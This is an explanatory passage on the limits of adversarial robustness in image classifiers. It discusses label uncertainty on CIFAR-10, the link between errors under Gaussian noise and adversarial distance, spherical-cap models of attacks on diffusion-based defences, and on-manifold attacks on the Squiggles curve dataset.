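Concentration does not depend on labels, so randomly shuffling the labels in an image dataset would leave the estimated limit on robustness unchanged, even though it would make the classification task hopeless. Zhang and Evans (2021) argued in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the standard limits are too optimistic for this reason.

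They illustrated the problem with two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, separated by a flat boundary halfway between them. The region that expands least is a half-space on the side of one cloud farthest from the other class. A classifier with that error set would get the easiest points wrong and the ambiguous ones near the boundary right, whereas trained classifiers tend to make their errors near the boundary.

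To look for more realistic error sets, Zhang and Evans used a version of the CIFAR-10 test images that many people had labelled. They calculated each image's label uncertainty by taking the share of people who chose the most popular alternative label, subtracting the share who chose the official label, and adding 1. The result is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. The images that the leading robust classifiers got wrong had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over all images was below 0.1.

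They then repeated the search for the region that expands least, but considered only regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of at least 8% and shifts of up to 8/255 per pixel, the estimated limit on robust accuracy fell from 90% to about 82%. The best trained model at the time had 66% robust accuracy and an ordinary error rate of about 8%.

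That model failed under attack on 34% of images. Ordinary errors account for 8 percentage points of this, the requirement that errors fall on uncertain images for about 8, and the concentration of the data, which is the geometric effect the spheres were built to illustrate, for only about 2. The data do not explain the remaining 16 points (own calculation).

The threshold of 0.17 comes from existing classifiers, so the 82% applies to classifiers that make the same kind of mistakes. The 82% also comes from a heuristic search, this time on only 10,000 images, so the true limit under this condition could be higher.

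Later claims of higher robust accuracy have not always held up. One defence passes each image through a diffusion model, a generative model that builds images by removing noise in many small steps, before classifying it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that this defence had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 in the original tests, 46.84% and 45.83% in two later evaluations with stronger attacks, and 16.8% in a third evaluation that removed the effect of the model's random numbers. Even the original figure was well below both 82% and 93.7%.

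### Errors in noise

The geometry of the sphere does apply to noisy copies of a photograph. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixels of a photograph, nearly all the noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around the original. They are spread evenly in all directions, even though the photographs themselves may form clusters or stretched clouds.

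In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used this to connect two kinds of error. Suppose that the errors near a photograph form a half-space and that the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original photograph to the nearest error is then

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If the boundary is flat, an error rate of μ = 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 implies that the distance d from the original image to the nearest error is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

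The boundary of a neural network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real classifiers depart from the formula for a flat boundary. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance to the error found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle, when the copies typically lay 31.4 from the original. The formula predicts a poodle error 0.246 away, and the attack found one at 0.189. Another attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error only 0.024 away, so the formula can miss closer errors of other kinds.

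For the noisy copies, Ford and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for errors of any shape, so they did not have to assume a flat boundary. By this inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound for noisy images corresponds to the cap bound for the spheres. The five models they tested were already close to the limit. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved errors farther from the noisy images mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

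This is the strongest parallel between the spheres and real images, but it concerns errors on noisy images, which are not in the original test set. A network can have a low error rate on clean photographs and a high one on noisy photographs, and the formula uses the error rate on noisy images. The argument also assumes that noise never changes the correct label.

In at least one exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small shifts without getting better at classifying noisy digits. Ford and colleagues explained that the network's boundary is not close to flat, so the formula for clean images doesn't apply to it.

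The link with noise gives a simple test of a defence, which is whether it reduces errors on noisy images. Several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they hid the gradient from attackers did not reduce these errors. Eliminating errors in noise is hard, though. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

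Robustness to small shifts also does not carry over to every kind of corruption. Under the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

### Caps of attack directions

In their study of diffusion models, Liu and Wei used spherical caps to describe the region of successful attacks around an image, rather than the errors on a sphere of data. In their model, an attack's success depends on the angle between its direction and the best possible direction.

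A flat boundary produces this pattern. If the nearest error is at distance d, a shift of length L reaches an error when its cosine with the best direction is at least d/L, so the successful directions form a cap around the best one. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the best direction, so a random shift has to be about 55 times as long as the best one. An attacker who finds a direction with a cosine of 0.5 needs a shift only twice as long as the best one (own calculations).

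Liu and Wei used the cap model to explain why diffusion models look more robust than they are. A diffusion model uses different random numbers on each run, and the best attack direction changes with them. An attack is therefore weaker when its gradient was computed with a different set of random numbers. They found that how much weaker depends on the cosine between the best directions for the two sets, as the cap model predicts.

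The robustness that remained when Liu and Wei fixed the random numbers came instead from the diffusion model squeezing a neighbourhood of images with a radius of about 1.0 into one with a radius of about 0.24. According to them, the model mainly squeezes shifts that lead off the image manifold and largely preserves those along it. Such a defence would not help against errors like those the manifold attack found on the spheres. On CIFAR-10, the processed images ended up about 3.6 from the originals, while the attacked images had been only 1.1 away, so the defence did not work by restoring the original image.

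### Attacks restricted to a known manifold

The spheres showed that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. To see whether this is common in images, Kindermans and Staats created Squiggles, a dataset of small greyscale drawings of curves. The task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A computer generates each curve from a list of random numbers, so every list gives a valid image and the program can compute the correct label. People can also tell the answer by looking, which they can't do for points on a 500-dimensional sphere.

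Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image network with 34 layers on 66 million curves, without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. They then attacked it in two ways:

- An attack on the pixels, with a Euclidean shift of 0.15 that is very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%.
- An attack on the random numbers behind each curve, which can only produce valid curves, reduced its accuracy to 94.8% at its most effective size.

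Keeping the attack on the manifold therefore removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were hard cases, such as curves that almost touch themselves. Among ordinary errors, 53% were extremely close to the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of all curves. Errors found by attacking the random numbers were also closer to that boundary than typical curves, while pixel attacks succeeded on nearly any curve.

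The result appears to conflict with the findings on the spheres, where almost every point had an error nearby on the manifold. One difference is that every error on the spheres is equally blatant, because the two classes never touch. Kindermans and Staats made this point about both the spheres and the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, which also placed the classes on separate manifolds.

Another difference is the size of the shifts. The Squiggles curves come from 1,200 random numbers, of which 900 are standard normal and 300 are uniform between 0 and 2π. Their joint distribution is concentrated much like a high-dimensional sphere, so an isoperimetric bound applies. With an error rate of 1.25%, the bound guarantees only that about 1.4% of curves have an error within a distance of 0.075, the size at which the attack was most effective. At a distance of 4.8, the largest that Kindermans and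 Staats tried, at least 37% of curves must have an error that close (own calculations). The attack found errors for no more than 5.2% of the curves at any size.

The attack at the largest size therefore missed most of the errors that must exist. Kindermans and Staats noticed that the attack's success stopped increasing with its size, and explained that large moves often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. Their finding holds for small changes to a curve, which are what matter for adversarial examples, but it does not show that errors on the manifold are far from most curves on the scale that the cap bound describes.

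They also tested whether the network fails off the manifold because it was not trained there. Adding random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, raised accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The noise turns the thin manifold into a thicker region that includes the attacked images. Most of the remaining successful attacks were on difficult curves.

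Training with noise helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats suggested that natural datasets have too few images and too many doubtful labels for this training to work as well. Their own network needed a lot of data. Its ordinary accuracy was only 89.35% when they trained it on about 33,000 curves instead of 66 million.

Doubling the width and height of the images raised ordinary accuracy to 99.59%, and attacks on the manifold reduced it only to 98.62%, but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. With noise training, its accuracy was 88.52% under a shift of 0.30, which changes each pixel as much as 0.15 did in the smaller images. The researchers did not expect noise training to keep working indefinitely as images grow, because the volume around the manifold increases exponentially with the size of the attack, and covering it takes ever more data.
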